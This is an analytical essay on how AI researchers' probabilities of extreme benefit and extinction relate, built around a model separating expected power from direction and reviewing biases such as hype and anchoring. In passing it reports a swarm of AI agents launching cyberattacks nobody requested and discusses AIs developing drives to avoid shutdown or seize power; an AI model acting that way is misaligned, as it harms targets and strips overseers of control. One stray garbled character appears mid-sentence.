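| AI prevents crimes | 32 | 34 | −3 |
| AI determines our leisure activities | −8 | −5 | 2 |
| AI can optimize itself | 30 | 58 | 29 |
| AI is humorous | −60 | −1 | 32 |

The experts were close to neutral about both AI for crime prevention and AI that plans people's free time. They considered crime prevention useful but risky, and saw little benefit or risk in planning free time. They were equally positive about AI that improves itself and AI with a sense of humor, but they expected large benefits and some risk from self-improvement and considered a sense of humor merely harmless. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so any of these averages could easily be off by 20 points, but most of the contrasts are larger than that.

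The same pattern holds across the whole list. Among scenarios with the same overall rating, experts tended to rate the riskier ones as more useful too, with a correlation of about +0.5. For the public it was about +0.8. (Both figures are calculated from the published correlations between the three ratings.) This is almost a mathematical necessity if people form their overall rating by weighing benefits against risks, because a riskier scenario then needs more benefit to reach the same total. A question about the balance of benefits and risks records only that total, so it can't distinguish a researcher who expects both extremes from one who expects neither.

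This limits what we can learn from the largest comparison of American experts with the American public, which Pew Research Center published in 2025. Of about 1,000 AI experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of US adults. When asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public, 11% were more excited and 51% were more concerned.

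Pew's figures clearly show that experts are more favorable to AI overall, but not whether the excited experts thought the dangers were small or large but worth facing. People could also answer that they were equally excited and concerned, which might mean they felt both strongly or felt little of either.

A question about how soon to build advanced AI has the same weakness. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Those who wanted AGI sooner tended to be less worried about catastrophe. People who wanted it soon rated their agreement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" at 3.4 out of 5 on average, while those who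 never wanted it built rated theirs at 1.8.

That looks like the affect heuristic, with enthusiasts dismissing the danger, but it could have other explanations. Field didn't ask how beneficial AGI would be, and people already take the danger into account when they choose a preferred date. A person who expects AGI to cure most diseases but also sees a serious chance of extinction might well choose "eventually, but not soon", the most common choice among the safety researchers. So might a person who expects little from AGI and sees no reason to hurry. Anyone who becomes convinced that AGI is dangerous also has a good reason to want it later, whatever they feel about it.

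Even on risk alone, the answer to a single question can be misleading. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks. At least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

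## Belief in AI's power as a common cause of both expectations

The more powerful a researcher expects advanced AI to be, the more reason they have to expect both large benefits and large harms from it, whether or not they like the technology. If researchers disagree about how powerful AI will be, those who assign a higher probability to flourishing should therefore also tend to assign a higher probability to extinction.

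### The argument from power

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued in separate essays that AI could bring great benefits and great dangers. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he writes that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad its risks could be. He has in mind AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

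In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei starts from the same definition and asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in the world. They might have hostile goals, terrorists might use them to cause destruction, or a dictator might use them to seize power. The same abilities justify both great hopes and great fears because they are useful for almost any purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) compares AI to the human mind, which is also capable of great good and great ill.

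In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) discusses the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The attacks did little damage, but Amodei argues that an equally misaligned swarm with greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. Greater abilities would also make a well-behaved swarm more useful.

Nick Bostrom also expects immense benefits and unprecedented risks from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

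His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* must be below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, *x* would have to be below 33%.

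This calculation counts only people already alive, and it compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. When Bostrom allows for delays that make it safer, waiting a few years is often better if the initial risk is high. Still, the calculation shows how someone could want superintelligence while thinking there is a serious chance it will kill everyone, so wanting to build AI soon is weak evidence that a person thinks it is safe.

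### A model with two beliefs

We can separate how powerful a researcher expects AI to be from how well they expect it to turn out. Let *T* be the probability they give to AI having an extreme effect, good or bad, and let *q* be the probability that an extreme effect would be good. Their probability of an extremely good outcome is then *Tq*, and their probability of an extremely bad one is *T*(1 − *q*). A researcher with a *T* of 50% and a *q* of 90% gives a 45% chance to an extremely good outcome and a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

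Suppose a field consists of four equally large groups. Half of the researchers have a *T* of 10% and half have a *T* of 50%. Within each half, one group is hopeful about the direction of AI's effect and the other is doubtful. In the third column below, *q* is 0.9 for the hopeful and 0.5 for the doubtful. In the last column they disagree more, and *q* is 1 for the hopeful and 0.4 for the doubtful.

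| *T* | View of direction | Extremes if they disagree less about direction | Extremes if they disagree more about direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hopeful | 9% good, 1% bad | 10% good, 0% bad |
| 10% | Doubtful | 5% good, 5% bad | 4% good, 6% bad |
| 50% | Hopeful | 45% good, 5% bad | 50% good, 0% bad |
| 50% | Doubtful | 25% good, 25% bad | 20% good, 30% bad |

The third and last columns have the same means, 21% for the good extreme and 9% for the bad one. But the correlation between the extremes is +0.22 in the third column, because disagreement about power makes the two probabilities rise and fall together. It is −0.15 in the last column, because disagreement about direction makes one probability higher when the other is lower.

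A formula gives the balance between these two effects. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here the product of the two extremes is *T*²*q*(1 − *q*). Let *t* and *m* be the average values of *T* and *q*, and assume that the two vary independently across people. The average of *T*² is then Var(*T*) + *t*², and the average of *q*(1 − *q*) is *m*(1 − *m*) − Var(*q*). Multiplying these and subtracting the product of the averages, *t*²*m*(1 − *m*), leaves:

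covariance = Var(*T*) × *m*(1 − *m*) − Var(*q*) × (Var(*T*) + *t*²)

In the table, *t* is 0.3, *m* is 0.7 and Var(*T*) is 0.04, so the part due to disagreement about power is 0.04 × 0.21, or 0.0084. In the third column Var(*q*) is 0.04, so we subtract 0.04 × 0.13, or 0.0052, and the covariance is +0.0032. In the last column Var(*q*) is 0.09, so we subtract 0.0117 and get −0.0033. The covariance is zero when Var(*q*) is about 0.065, which would mean a *q* of about 0.95 for the hopeful and 0.45 for the doubtful.

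The Dirichlet baseline of about −0.17 is a special case of this model in which disagreement about direction wins.

An analyst could estimate both kinds of disagreement from AI Impacts' anonymized answers. Adding a respondent's probabilities for the two extremes gives *T*, and dividing the probability for the good extreme by *T* gives *q*. It would be impossible to calculate *q* for people who answered zero for both extremes, and the果 estimate would be unreliable for those who gave tiny probabilities. Someone who answered 1% for each would have a *q* of 0.5, but might have meant only "very unlikely". Respondents who had no view and put 20% on every outcome would have a *T* of 40%, so they would appear to believe strongly in AI's power.

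### How feelings could still matter

The affect heuristic could operate within this model by changing *q*. Suppose that the hopeful researchers in the table are people who like AI and the doubtful ones are people who don't. In the third column, those who like AI give a higher probability to flourishing and a lower one to extinction than those who don't like it but expect it to be equally powerful. The affect heuristic predicts this difference, yet the two probabilities are positively correlated across all four groups. Researchers' feelings could therefore influence their estimates even if the survey data showed a positive correlation.

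Comparing respondents with the same *T* wouldn't reveal that influence either. Each respondent's probabilities for the two extremes would add up to *T*, so the correlation between the two probabilities would be −1 whatever the respondents felt. A researcher would have to measure feelings separately and check whether they correlate with *q*.

The argument from power also makes it harder to test whether good news about AI lowers researchers' estimates of extinction risk. An AI that can cure diseases must be very capable, and researchers who infer this might raise their estimates. That could cancel out any decrease caused by warmer feelings toward AI, and the experiment would seem to show that neither effect exists.

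A better experiment would vary power and appeal separately. Some researchers could read about an impressive AI feat with no obvious benefit or harm, such as a proof in pure mathematics. Others could read something that makes AI more likable without making it seem more capable. If researchers reason from AI's power, reading about the proof should raise the probabilities they give to both extremes. If they rely on the affect heuristic, the second text should raise their probability of flourishing and lower their probability of extinction.

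### Forecasters who disagree about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute has data on what else people expect when their extinction estimates differ widely. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an eight-week project from April and May 2023 in which 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "skeptics" discussed the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, while nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a strong forecasting record. During the project, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

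Everyone also gave probabilities for other outcomes by 2100, at a participant's suggestion. Several of these involved "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Rosenberg and colleagues measured well-being by how people in the median country rate their lives from 0 to 10. In 2020–22 that country was Bolivia, with a score of about 5.7. The table shows some of the median answers.

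| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| People deploy powerful AI, and well-being is above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| People deploy powerful AI, and well-being is between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| People develop powerful AI but don't deploy it widely | 4% | 20.4% |
| Powerful AI intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| Powerful AI causes human extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |

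The concerned group gave higher probabilities to both extremes, and the skeptics favored outcomes in between. The concerned group's median probability of widespread flourishing was almost three times the skeptics', whereas we would expect it to be lower if a general dislike of AI had produced the group's extinction estimates. A stronger belief in AI's power would explain why both of its estimates were higher.

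But different beliefs about AI's power can't explain the whole disagreement. If the groups differed only in *T*, both extremes would differ by the same factor. The concerned group's median was 2.8 times as high as the other group's for flourishing and hundreds of times as high for intentional extinction, so the groups must also disagree about whether AI's effects would be good or bad. The concerned group resembles the doubtful researchers with a *T* of 50% in the invented example, and the other group resembles the hopeful ones with a *T* of 10%. People who expected AI to be more powerful also had more doubts about whether its effects would be good. The covariance formula assumes that these two beliefs are unrelated, so it wouldn't apply to a field made up of these groups.

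These findings are tentative because they come from only 22 people. The concerned group's median for high well-being fell within the middle half of the skeptics' forecasts, so the groups overlapped a good deal on that outcome. The medians also don't show whether the same concerned participants gave high probabilities to both extremes. Because the organizers chose participants for their opposing views on extinction, the pattern may differ among AI researchers in general.

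Both groups thought powerful AI would very probably exist by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the skeptics, but they disagreed about how much it would change the world. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, and the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. The median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics. Every concerned participant gave such growth a higher probability than any skeptic did.

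Some skeptics expected slower change because they thought many important tasks would still need humans even after AI could do 95% of cognitive work, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others thought AI would need much better robots to gain power in the physical world, or that society would choose not to deploy it widely.

Part of the gap between the two groups came from the 2100 deadline. The concerned group gave a median chance of 40% that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome within the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The concerned group expected most of the danger to come before 2100, while the skeptics expected it to be spread over centuries. A skeptic who expects AI to become dominant in 2450 will therefore give low probabilities to extreme outcomes by 2100 without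 thinking that AI is a minor technology.

This makes the results harder to apply to the five-outcome question, which concerns the long run and assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Disagreement about when AI will become powerful should therefore have little effect on the answers. A high *T* has to come from a belief that such machines would enormously change humanity's prospects, so researchers in the AI Impacts surveys may disagree less about *T* than the concerned participants and the skeptics did.

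### Measuring size and direction separately

In LEAP, its regular survey of experts and forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute asks how large AI's effect will be, but not whether it will be good or bad. It uses the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

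According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in spring 2026 experts on average gave AI a 24% chance of being at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. The total of 35% is close to the average *T* of 30% in the invented example. The comparison is loose, since a technology could matter as much as agriculture without leading to anything like extinction or universal flourishing.

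The same survey asked whether AI's overall effect on the United States would be positive over the next 20 years.

| | Average expected level by 2040 | Share expecting a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8.06 | 57.5% |
| Superforecasters | 7.89 | 69.8% |
| Public | 7.25 | 42.0% |

Superforecasters expected a slightly smaller effect than experts did, but more of them expected it to be positive. The public expected the smallest effect and was the least likely to expect a positive one. This fits the idea that beliefs about size and direction are separate, although three group averages are very weak evidence. The correlation between the two beliefs among individual experts would be more informative. It still would not show whether experts who expect a larger effect think disaster is more likely, because the question about direction covers only the overall balance.

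Other answers show that many experts expect AI to have substantial effects, both good and bad. About 73% thought it would make people better at solving problems, and about 68% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships, so at least 41% must have expected both. Neither effect is extreme, but someone who expected AI to change people's lives very little would have less reason to expect either.

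Experts have also come to expect more from AI. Among those who took part in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89. If belief in AI's power leads people to expect both extreme benefits and extreme harms, respondents to a new five-outcome survey might give higher probabilities to extinction and flourishing than respondents did in 2023.

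Shorter timelines alone haven't had that effect in the past. The average probability respondents gave to extreme outcomes fell slightly in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, even though they expected high-level machine intelligence much sooner than respondents in 2022 had. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if that happens, expected it by 2050. We can infer little about *T* from such a date unless we also know what the expert thinks will happen afterwards.

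### Tools and agents

Disagreement about what AI will be like may affect both *T* and *q*. Field found that experts' beliefs tend to form two clusters. Experts who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. Experts who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to think that sufficiently advanced systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control.

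This may be a disagreement about direction, because a tool that people can always switch off could still be powerful enough to help end most diseases. An expert with the tool view could therefore have a high *T* and a *q* close to 1. But the tool view can also go with a low *T*. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's skeptics expected AI to remain a tool and therefore to affect the world about as much as the internet has. Field didn't ask about benefits, so the survey can't show which position is more common among experts with the tool view.

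Safety researchers in the survey differed from academics about both AI's power and people's ability to control it. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about was 1.86, compared with 3.18 for academics. They agreed more strongly that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI (3.57 versus 2.40) and less strongly that people can always turn off badly behaved AIs (1.29 versus 2.93). As in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the more worried group expected more from AI and had less confidence that people could control it. However, the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people.

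Many experts may never have considered in detail how an AI's power could make it dangerous. One of the main arguments that it could is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the least worried respondents tended to know the least about such ideas. This may be because learning the argument makes people worry, or because people who are already worried look for it. Either way, an expert who has never heard of it could raise their estimate of AI's power without seeing a reason to raise their estimate of extinction risk.

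### Whether power makes catastrophe likely

One objection is that power alone doesn't make a catastrophe likely, because an AI able to kill everyone might have no reason to do so. Skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project argued that an AI could have a huge range of goals, only a small fraction of which would give it a reason to eliminate humanity. One pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their homes but have never tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth.

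Concerned participants replied that a more intelligent species can wipe out others without intending to. For example, the arrival of humans often led to the extinction of large mammals. An AI might likewise accept human deaths as a consequence of pursuing another goal. This reply shows that an AI's indifference to us isn't enough to keep us safe, but it doesn't show how likely that outcome is. Cockroaches have survived us while many large mammals haven't, and we can't tell from the history of other species which group humans would resemble.

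The objection also fails because defending the argument from power doesn't require thinking catastrophe likely. Amodei defends it but rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power. He says that people who make this claim mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof. In his experience, people who don't build AI systems greatly underestimate how often neat theories about the systems' behavior turn out to be wrong.

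Amodei's own case for concern is more modest. He argues that AI systems already behave in strange and unwanted ways for many reasons, and that as they become more capable, some of this behavior is likely to be persistent and some destructive. For example, an AI might rebel because its training data included stories about rebellious AIs, or it might decide that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to defeat everyone else. Amodei doesn't think any one of these scenarios has to be likely to justify concern, because systems that are intelligent, able to act on their own and hard to control could go wrong in some such way.

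A researcher needs only a small doubt of this kind to hold both expectations. Someone with a *T* of 50% who is 90% confident that an extreme effect would be good still gives extinction or something similarly bad a 5% chance. They could fully accept the objection and still be one of the optimists who take extinction seriously.

The objection is right that belief in AI's power is not enough by itself. Disagreement about power adds Var(*T*) × *m*(1 − *m*) to the covariance, which shrinks towards zero as *m* approaches 1. If the average *q* were 0.98 instead of 0.7, this contribution would fall by more than 90%. In a field where almost everyone was sure people would keep AI under control, researchers who expected more powerful AI would expect much more flourishing but hardly any more extinction.

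AI's power may also affect extreme benefits and extreme harms unequally. Amodei lists limits on what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of experiments, a lack of data and the laws of physics. He also includes human constraints, such as legal requirements for clinical trials, which a well-behaved AI would respect. An AI that disregarded laws or harm to people would be free of the human constraints, so some kinds of harm might come sooner than the benefits.

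Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants more directly whether power implies danger. Each participant estimated the probability of existential catastrophe assuming that the world economy grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said this growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Within the concerned group, five expected more risk and six expected less. Some participants argued that very useful AI would be a sign of dangerous AI to come, while others argued that people could get so much growth from AI only if they had it under control. On that view, the growth would be evidence for a higher *T* and a higher *q*.

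The concerned group found evidence of physical skill less ambiguous. All of them would have become more worried if, by 2030, an AI system with general robotic abilities could assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. One representative member would have given catastrophe a 21% chance if this happened and about 16% if it didn't. A representative skeptic would have given 1.1% in both cases. Some participants therefore saw a harmless demonstration of AI's power as a reason to worry, while others did not.

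During the project, one skeptic realized that AI might become so useful that people couldn't manage without it, which would make them less willing to regulate it or keep it out of places where it could do harm. The skeptic's estimate of the risk rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%, partly for other reasons. But this reasoning is the reverse of the affect heuristic, since a greater benefit made the technology seem more dangerous.

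If the risk of catastrophe depends on more than AI's power, estimates of it should also change when people learn how society is responding to AI. Amodei says the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies train and test their systems and on what governments require of them. Some concerned participants revised their estimates for reasons like these. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because growing public concern had made countries more likely to coordinate to slow AI down. Another went from 21% to 18% after realizing they had originally left regulation out of their reasoning.

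## Biases that could raise both estimates at once

Researchers who expect AI to be very powerful have a reason to expect both extreme benefits and extreme harms, but they may believe AI will be that powerful for bad reasons. Even a researcher who avoids the affect heuristic could therefore give estimates that are far too high for both flourishing and extinction.

In the model of power and direction, a bias of this kind raises *T*, the probability that AI has any extreme effect. Suppose the evidence supports a *T* of 20% and a researcher doubles it to 40%. If they are 80% confident that an extreme effect would be good, their estimate for flourishing rises from 16% to 32% and their estimate for extinction from 4% to 8%. If everyone doubled their *T*, the correlation between the two estimates would stay the same, but if only some people did, it would usually become more positive. A positive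 correlation in the survey data could therefore come from a bias that only some researchers have. Non-response and partition dependence can also raise both averages, but they affect the survey figures rather than what researchers believe.

### Overrating one's own field

People often choose a field because they think it matters, and then spend years among colleagues who agree. AI researchers who overrate their field's importance would probably expect AI to change the world enormously, for better or worse, and put little probability on a neutral outcome.

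Researchers at Linköping University in Sweden found a related bias when they asked more than 10,000 researchers to compare research practice in their own field with practice elsewhere (Rosund 2024, *Researchers overestimate their own honesty, finds study*). Neuroscience News reports that 29% thought their field was better at following good practice and 8% thought it was worse. Without bias, we would expect the two shares to be about equal. But the question was about ethics, and scientists can think their colleagues are unusually honest without thinking their work will transform the world.

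In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked some AI researchers to name one of the last occupations that machines could fully take over. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common kind of answer (91 people), ahead of jobs in the sciences (77) and health care (56). This may be field bias, with respondents overrating how hard their own kind of work is. However, Grace and colleagues also asked them when machines could replace AI researchers, so such jobs may just have been on their minds. This bias would also, if anything, lower both estimates, because someone who thinks machines will struggle to replace programmers should expect less from AI.

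Comparing AI experts with outsiders is more informative. In the LEAP survey, superforecasters expected AI to have almost as large an impact by 2040 as experts did. Superforecasters' careers don't depend on AI, so this is evidence against a large bias among the experts. The evidence isn't decisive, because some of LEAP's experts aren't AI scientists.

A better study would ask specialists in several fields, such as AI, synthetic biology and nuclear fusion, about the long-run effects of all these technologies. If field bias affects their answers, each group should give both extremes a higher probability for its own technology than the other groups do. Without that pattern, field bias would be an unlikely explanation for AI researchers' answers. Finding the pattern wouldn't prove bias, though, because the specialists might just know more about their own technology.

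### Hype and its critics

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". In a passage that Belshaw quotes in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Vinsel describes critics who accept promoters' claims about how much a technology will change society but replace the promised benefits with dangers. He was thinking of journalists and of academics who study emerging technologies, some of whom receive large grants to do so.

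In Vinsel's account, promoters talk up extreme benefits from AI, while critics talk up extreme harms. This could explain why one person expects both only if that person accepts the promoters' claims about AI's power and is unsure how things will turn out. That seems quite possible for a researcher who hears bold claims at work every day.

Some writers now apply the idea to AI companies. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that employees who warn of extinction are presenting their own work as supremely important and worth unprecedented investment, though he doesn't doubt their sincerity. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes a similar argument about Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off the recent debate. Coxon said the danger was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio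 replies that a warning can be accurate and still work as advertising, especially when OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering selling shares to the public.

This plausibly explains why companies might tolerate such warnings, but it doesn't explain the survey answers very well. Respondents answered anonymously, so an individual had nothing to gain by making AI sound powerful. If a financial stake in AI raised both estimates, industry researchers should give higher answers than academics at both extremes, but in 2023 the two groups gave very similar answers. However, "industry" includes many companies that don't sell advanced AI, so comparing only researchers at the leading developers with academics could give a different result.

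Hype might also work without money, by changing what researchers believe about AI's power. In that case their answers should rise as publicity grows. Publicity grew enormously between 2016 and 2023, yet Grace and colleagues found remarkably stable answers about what would follow high-level machine intelligence:

| Median probability | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
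| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

In 2023, the respondents' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. That forecast has already proved far too slow. If researchers had simply accepted promoters' claims about AI, we would expect them to have predicted progress that was too fast.

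However, researchers might have absorbed an exaggerated picture of AI before 2016 and kept it ever since, in which case their answers would be stable but too high.

### Stories of salvation and doom

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books by technologists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In that tradition, a corrupt world ends, and the saved live in new and better bodies in the perfect world that replaces it. In the technologists' version, intelligent machines transform the world, and people escape death by copying their minds into computers.

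Recent critics see the same pairing in warnings about extinction. Seymour calls the fear of a malevolent superintelligence the "dark obverse" of the singularity, the hoped-for moment when AI begins to improve itself beyond human understanding. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the AI industry has exploited a long history of stories about intelligent machines to set the terms of the debate.

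The resemblance to apocalyptic stories doesn't show that the stories caused the beliefs. People who reasoned carefully about a very powerful technology would also expect it to turn out either very well or very badly, so their conclusions would resemble those stories anyway.

Apocalyptic stories usually end in paradise or destruction, and rarely in a future that is only somewhat better than the present. A researcher who took their expectations from these stories should therefore put most of their probability on the extremes. But academics in the 2023 survey gave the three moderate outcomes medians that add up to 60%, compared with 15% for the two extremes. The stories could still have influenced the minority who did put most of their probability on the extremes.

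Researchers' views of how AI will behave also differ from the usual fictional plot, in which dangerous machines try to seize power. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. Respondents rated taking actions to gain power the least likely, and it was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance".

Another weak test is to compare researchers by where they were educated. Those educated in Asia gave higher median answers than those educated in North America for both flourishing and extinction, whereas we might expect the reverse if the Jewish and Christian tradition were the main influence. But Asia has many Christians, apocalyptic traditions of its own and plenty of science fiction, so this result counts only against the narrowest version of the idea.

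### Scenarios that are easy to imagine

People tend to judge an event more likely when they can picture it easily. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologist Steven Sherman and co-authors told students that an invented disease was spreading on their campus. Students who imagined catching it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, then thought they were more likely to get it. Those who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

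People have written detailed scenarios for both extremes of AI's effects. Amodei's essays describe millions of tireless geniuses curing diseases, and also swarms of AI agents attacking computer systems. Few people write essays about a future in which AI is moderately useful. Researchers who judge an outcome's probability by how easily they can picture it are therefore likely to overrate both extremes and underrate the middle.

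There is a little evidence that this happens, since respondents gave slightly higher estimates of extinction when the question mentioned loss of control.

Field gave AI experts longer texts to read. Each expert read one of four texts, chosen at random, and rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after. The first text was an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on the difficulty of giving machines the right goals. The second was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The third was an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction.

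Respondents became very slightly more concerned, but the change could have been due to chance, and the vivid scenario raised concern no more than the magazine article did. They found Russell's text the most convincing. Some of their comments suggest that experts may distrust a good story. One respondent complained that a text offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

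Vividness may still affect experts. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and groups of that size can reveal only large effects. Field also gave each person only one short text, whereas an AI researcher may have been picturing the same scenarios for years. The statements didn't cover benefits, so the experiment couldn't show whether a vivid text raises expectations of both benefits and harms. A larger version could give some researchers a detailed account of flourishing and others an equally detailed account of ordinary progress, then ask everyone the five-outcome question.

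### Estimates copied from other people

Several prominent estimates of the risk from AI are close together. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon, estimated it at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, was asked about that estimate on British television and called it "not unreasonable", according to Ball. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) accuses people in the industry of adopting round numbers because others have.

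Copying makes estimates look better supported than they are. If ten researchers all estimate 10%, their agreement is some evidence that the figure is reasonable if they reached it independently, but not if nine of them copied the tenth. Copying would raise estimates of both extreme benefits and extreme harms if researchers took their views from people who expect both, as Amodei does.

Jones offers no evidence of copying, and similar numbers alone don't establish it. TechSpot quotes Hinton as saying that he happens to agree with Elon Musk on a 10 to 20% chance that AI will take over, but this is "just a wild guess". Hinton could have got the number from Musk, or both could have picked a round figure to mean "unlikely, but far from negligible".

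The surveys give two reasons to doubt that researchers copied much from public figures. The median estimates for extinction didn't change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although the two open letters about AI safety appeared in between and Hinton left Google to speak about the danger. The answers also varied widely. On the question about extinction from AI in general, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points.

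About 55% of respondents also thought that concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Most didn't see themselves as following their colleagues, as 56% thought they disagreed at least moderately with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive.

Researchers could still have copied an older number. The median for an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016, and some later respondents had probably seen it reported. If they repeated it, the median would stay stable, just as it would if they judged independently.

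An experiment with the American public shows how hard copying is to recognize. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* measured how participants' estimates of AI risk changed after they read arguments that AI is risky. The argument that experts take the risk seriously was the least effective at raising them. It gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, so participants who had started with a higher number may have copied the experts by lowering their estimates towards 5%.

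*Why They Disagree* (2025) reports that months of structured exchanges between opposing experts on AI risk produced little convergence. But people have little reason to copy an opponent, and trusted colleagues may influence them more. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who rejects predictions of extinction by 2030, thinks Coxon's posts reveal a view that may be common inside OpenAI and Anthropic (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026). Such a view could spread through conversation, but it could also reflect whom the companies hire or what their staff have seen their models do.

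To tell these explanations apart, AI Impacts could show a random half of respondents a well-known researcher's estimate before they give their own. If that group's answers moved towards it, copying would be a real concern.

### How hope and dread can coexist

The explanations so far involve mistaken beliefs about AI's power. Feelings could also raise both estimates, if people can feel strongly positive and strongly negative about AI at once.

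In the affect heuristic, people judge something by their one overall feeling about it. But the psychologists John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson argued in 1994 that people evaluate things through partly separate positive and negative processes. Often one gets stronger as the other gets weaker, but either can change by itself, and both can be strong at once, as in someone about to make a first parachute jump.

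Megan Thompson, Mark Zanna and Dale Griffin proposed a way to measure the resulting ambivalence. A person rates how positive their positive feelings about something are, ignoring the negative ones, and then does the reverse. If *P* is the positive rating and *N* the negative rating, the index is:

ambivalence = (*P* + *N*)/2 − |*P* − *N*|

The first part is the average strength of the two feelings. The second part subtracts the gap between them, because a person whose feelings are mostly on one side isn't torn. The table gives three examples.

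| Positive | Negative | Average | Gap | Ambivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The people in the top two rows are equally hopeful about AI, but only the one in the top row is also afraid of it. The people in the top and bottom rows both feel slightly more positive than negative, so they might give the same answer if asked which feeling is stronger, even though their ambivalence scores are very different.

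Putting survey probabilities into this formula would be a mistake, because two people who both give extinction a 5% chance may dread it to very different degrees.

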